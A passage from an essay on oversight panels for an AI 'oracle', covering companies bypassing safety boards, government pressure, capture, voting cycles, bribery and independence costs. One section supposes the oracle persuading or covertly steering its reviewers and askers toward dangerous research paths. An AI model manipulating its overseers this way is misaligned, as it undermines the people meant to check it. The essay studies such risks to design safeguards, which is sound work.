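The court therefore looks either completely compliant or fairly demanding, depending on when counting starts. Its judges have given other figures. KBIA (2013) reports that the court required changes to 24.4% of applications in one three-month period. Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies* quotes a former member, James Boasberg, who put the share at about 20%. He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular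 computer.

An oracle's panel would look like a rubber stamp too if its staff helped people rewrite their questions before the vote. The panel should count questions as first submitted and record how they change. But even a high rate of changes doesn't show that the reviewers changed the right things, as ethics boards' attention to consent forms suggests. Reviewers may also grow sympathetic to regular applicants through the contact needed to improve applications. Walton told Congress that the surveillance court's legal staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, and nobody meets the staff that often on behalf of the targets.

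Even careful judges can miss important facts if an application leaves them out. In 2016 and 2017, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given another American agency information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. A lawyer working for Page might have found this out quickly. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint an outside lawyer to present other arguments, mainly in cases that raise new legal questions, but it rarely does so for routine applications.

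Michael Osterholm made a similar complaint about the bird flu hearing, where the experts on how easily others could repeat the work did such research themselves. For an oracle, the obvious remedy is to pay someone to argue against each question. This opponent would need to see the whole application and have the time and money to consult her own specialists. She would represent the people an answer might harm, who would otherwise have nobody at the meeting. Seven reviewers together spend 14 hours on a typical question, so the total would double if she spent 14 hours preparing her case. One more person would also know what the asker wanted to find out. An operator could limit the expense by assigning an opponent only to questions the reviewers found hard and to a random sample of the rest. The sample would help catch questions that look easy only because the asker left something out.

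Someone appointed to argue against approving questions might stop trying if she lost almost every case, and might avoid annoying the committee if she depended on it for her contract. Someone outside the committee should therefore hire her. She should not be judged only by how many questions she stops, because that would give her a reason to exaggerate every danger.

### A company in a hurry

A company that builds an oracle will usually want to use it quickly, especially if a rival has one. Microsoft and OpenAI recognised this problem and created a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft describes the board as a way to review the most capable models before release, and says it reviewed GPT-4.

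Microsoft seems to have bypassed the safety board at least once. Roose (2024), in the *New York Times* article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some of them had used an early version. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, adds that nobody mentioned the missed review to OpenAI's independent directors during a six-hour meeting, and that one of them heard about it from an employee in the hallway afterwards.

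In 2026, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Futurism, she said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review* reports that she checked with the company's top lawyer, whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model to the board anyway. Other summaries of her testimony say that the model bypassed the board, so the outcome remains unclear. In either version, the board's authority depended on an executive checking what Altman had said.

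In both episodes, the reported problem was that the board might not see the model at all, so better voting rules would not have helped. An oracle's operators could instead build the machine to accept only questions that carry the panel's digital signature. Existing cryptographic methods can split a signing key among seven people so that at least four of them must cooperate to use it. An executive who wanted to skip the review would then need help from four members or from the engineers who maintained the signature check. He might also have someone copy the model and run it elsewhere, so the operators would have to guard the model as closely as the keys.

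Hurry can also affect a board that sees everything, because refusing becomes more expensive as a launch approaches. Suppose a false approval would do $1 billion of harm on average. If a delay costs $1 million, the board should ask for one when the chance of danger is above one in 1,000. But the company can make caution look unreasonable by booking the hall, buying advertisements and promising the product to customers. If a delay then costs $100 million, the board should, by the same reasoning, accept a risk of up to one in ten, even though the danger hasn't changed.

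OpenAI found one way to reduce this pressure before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. A company representative told reporters that testing time would be tight, so executives agreed on what Sun Journal calls a "fallback plan" to release an earlier version, which staff had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. The launch could then go ahead on the same day even if the reviewers objected. An oracle's panel could similarly ask for a safer backup question in advance, so that a refusal would not leave the asker with nothing. This would reduce the pressure only if the backup were nearly as useful as the original.

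The reviewers of GPT-4o's risks could only advise. OpenAI has since given its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay releases. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, 2025) whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has never objected or the company has always obeyed its objections.

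Competition can weaken even written rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since one company's caution may achieve little if anyone can get the same answer from a rival. But each company can then cite the other to justify relaxing its rules, and both may end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone. Outsiders could check such claims more easily if the panel, before relaxing a rule, had to publish evidence that the rival had given its users the dangerous capability.

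### Governments that can refuse permission

A government can pressure a panel through the company that runs the oracle. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice.

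Participation in such a scheme is only formally voluntary, because a company that has lost the use of its best models for 19 days will take the next request seriously, regardless of the order's terms on licences. If the company appointed the panel, the panel's members would know that an unwelcome decision could cost their employer far more than their salaries.

Officials might want a panel to be stricter or laxer. They could ask it to refuse questions from foreign scientists, or to approve a question about a weapon that it would refuse from anyone else. Sometimes they would be right, because they might know of a threat that the members didn't. But outsiders could not tell a sound reason from a bad one. By early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about how its AI testing framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses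 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

A law could require officials to put any instruction to the panel in writing, give a reason, and send a copy to a court or a legislative committee with security clearance. This would reduce secrecy, since more people would learn what worried the government, and perhaps cause a delay of a few days. In an emergency, the government could still act first and file the paperwork afterwards. The surveillance court's experience suggests that the judges should also hear from somebody who opposes the instruction.

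If the government were kept out entirely, a company with a very capable oracle might become hard to control, since the state is one of the few bodies strong enough to stop it. The 30-day period gives officials access to a model that the public can't yet use. They need this access to test it properly, but they could also use the model for other purposes. It would be reasonable to require, as a condition of access, a record of their questions that an independent inspector can examine.

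### An oracle that influences its reviewers

The oracle may also influence the panel, because panel members and askers use its answers to decide what to ask next. Recent experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much an AI can change people's minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 participants use a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

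The results are consistent with each other if persuasion works mainly when an AI can argue its case directly and at length. The earlier panel of seven misses 3.3% of dangerous questions under the four-objection rule. It would miss 3.9% if covert influence reduced each reviewer's chance of objecting by one percentage point, and 31% if an open argument reduced it by 21 points. Opinions on economic policy are different from objections to a question, so these figures show only how quickly a panel's errors can grow.

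Operators should not let the oracle argue for approving a question. A committee member who wants to know why a proposed experiment is safe would do better to ask a human specialist. If she asked the oracle, she would get a fluent answer from the one participant that knows far more than she does.

Eight weeks may also be too short a test. Panel members might work with an oracle for years and come to trust it because it had usually been right. They might also work with it on the very subjects they rule on, whereas the chatbot in the experiment could discuss an economic policy only when one came up in conversation. Rotating members off the panel every year would limit such trust, but they would leave just as they became good at the job.

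An oracle can steer people without changing anyone's opinion of what is safe. Suppose a team asks which of two approaches to a vaccine looks more promising, and the oracle names the one that involves growing a more dangerous virus. The team's next ten questions will be about that approach, and each may seem reasonable. If this happens at 20 points in a project, the oracle can lead an honest team down any of 2²⁰, or about a million, paths. The poisoner in the earlier example used the same number of answers to find his recipe.

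Operators could test such advice by sometimes picking an approach at random, as with the research projects discussed earlier. They could also take some questions from a list fixed before the oracle exists, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. Because the list is fixed, people can't update it as they learn more, but the oracle can't influence it either.

### Who benefits from an approved question

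A panel that resisted all these pressures would still hold a great deal of power. If it has time for 300 questions a year and receives 3,000 harmless ones, it has to reject nine tenths of them for reasons unrelated to safety. Its choices will decide which patients get an answer about their disease that year. A company whose question goes first may win a market worth billions, and a panel member who knew this could buy its shares.

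Even in a fair vote, the chair may be able to decide the result by choosing the order in which questions are compared. Suppose three members have to choose one question about a cancer drug (C), a hardier crop (H) or a better battery (B). The first prefers C to H to B, the second H to B to C, and the third B to C to H. Two of the three prefer C to H, two prefer H to B, and two prefer B to C, so every question loses to one of the others. If the chair starts with H against B, H wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to H. Condorcet discovered such cycles in the 18th century. The committee could prevent this by drawing the order of the votes at random, or by having someone else decide which of the safe questions should go first.

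Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried in their 2012 paper that the first group to have an oracle could gain enormous power over everyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count exclusive access to advanced AI among the main ways a few people could seize control of a country. A committee reduces this danger because nobody can use the oracle alone. But its members are also a small group with exclusive control, and they could approve questions that serve their own ambitions.

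The number of committee members who would have to conspire to get a question approved depends on the decision rule. On a committee of seven, if it takes four objections to refuse a question, any four members can approve whatever they like. If one objection is enough, all seven have to conspire. This protects better against dangerous approvals but makes extortion easier, because any one member can block the others' questions and demand favours for letting them through.

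The 2012 paper also warned that people tend to work around an obstructive bureaucracy. This limits a panel's power, but not in a helpful way. A panel that takes months or seems to favour its friends gives honest askers a reason to reword their questions, use a less careful oracle or, like the people who ran the Indian tests, not ask at all. The panel may then be strictest with the people who least need watching, because they are the ones who still apply.

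### What independence costs

Separate funding would remove the simplest kind of pressure, the threat by the company or the government to cut the panel's budget. Reviewing 300 questions a year would cost about $840,000 at the rates used earlier, and an endowment of $21 million would pay for that indefinitely if it earned 4% a year after inflation. The panel could keep its work just as secret, but reviews might slow down if the number of questions doubled, because its income would not grow to match. Somebody would also have to choose the endowment's trustees, and a determined government or company might try to capture them first.

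Drawing members by lot would make it harder to know whom to bribe. A corrupt asker needs to win over four people to control a permanent panel of seven under the four-objection rule. If a computer instead draws seven reviewers for each question from a pool of 100, the asker has to win over 50 people to have an even chance of controlling at least four of the seven.

He could still do a lot of harm with fewer. Suppose he controls 20 of the 100 reviewers, who always approve his questions, and each of the others objects to 80% of the dangerous ones. A panel drawn at random would approve about 21% of his dangerous questions, compared with 3.3% if nobody were corrupt. He would have four or more of his own people on a panel only 2.8% of the time, but two or three are often enough when honest reviewers make mistakes. If he could resubmit a refused question to a new panel each time, he would need about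 five attempts on average to get it approved. A refused question should therefore go back to the same seven people.

Random selection also means clearing 100 people instead of seven to handle dangerous questions. Each would see only the questions they were drawn to review, but every new reviewer would need time to learn the job. A small branch of virology may not have 100 qualified people in the world, and many of those who are qualified would have worked together. A lottery among people with the same employers and opinions would protect against bribery but hardly at all against a shared point of view.

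Publishing questions and dissents would let outsiders notice favouritism. If a panel had approved 40 questions from one company and none from its rivals, a journalist could ask why. But they could also guide malicious readers, as published rulings could. Delaying publication by five years would help with subjects where ordinary research soon catches up, but not with a method of making a pandemic virus. For questions that dangerous, the panel could publish only how many there were, their general subject and who asked them, and let an inspector read the rest.

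The committee should probably not publish how each member voted. A company that pays a member to approve a question wants proof that he did so, and a public vote provides it. With a secret ballot, he could take the money and still vote against the question. Secrecy also protects honest members from threats. But it makes lazy members harder to identify, so an inspector with access to the ballots would need to check whether somebody like Coast's chair was voting without reading the applications.

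Giving several bodies a veto would make it hard to capture enough of them to get a dangerous question approved. Suppose three independent panels of seven each use the four-objection rule, and a question needs approval from all three. Together they miss about 0.004% of dangerous questions. If somebody captures one panel and makes it approve everything, the other two still let through only about 0.11%. As long as the panels are honest, false refusals rise only from 0.27% with one panel to 0.8% with three. But someone who wanted to stop a rival's questions would need to capture only one panel.

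Giving several panels a veto also slows decisions. If each panel takes half a week on average, and waiting times follow the simple queue described earlier, three panels in succession take a week and a half. If they work at the same time, they take about 0.9 weeks, because the asker has to wait for the slowest. The total work rises from 14 hours per question to 42, and 21 people learn what the question was. The benefit of several vetoes nearly disappears if the panels rely on the same adviser or share a blind spot, so it would make more sense for the company, the government and an independent university to appoint one panel each than for the company to appoint all three.

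Appeals protect people whom a captured or careless panel has treated unfairly. To appeal, an asker needs to know why the panel refused, so the panel has to give up some secrecy. A secret explanation is of little use, as inventors under patent secrecy orders have found. Appeals also make approval more likely, since only refused askers bring them. If a second panel can overturn a refusal, and every refused asker with a dangerous question appeals, the share of dangerous questions that are approved rises from 3.3% to 6.5%.

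The paid opponent could restore the balance by appealing against approvals. To give her time to appeal, the panel would have to hold every approved question for a fixed period, perhaps a week, before it went to the oracle. This would delay even questions whose answers might save lives.
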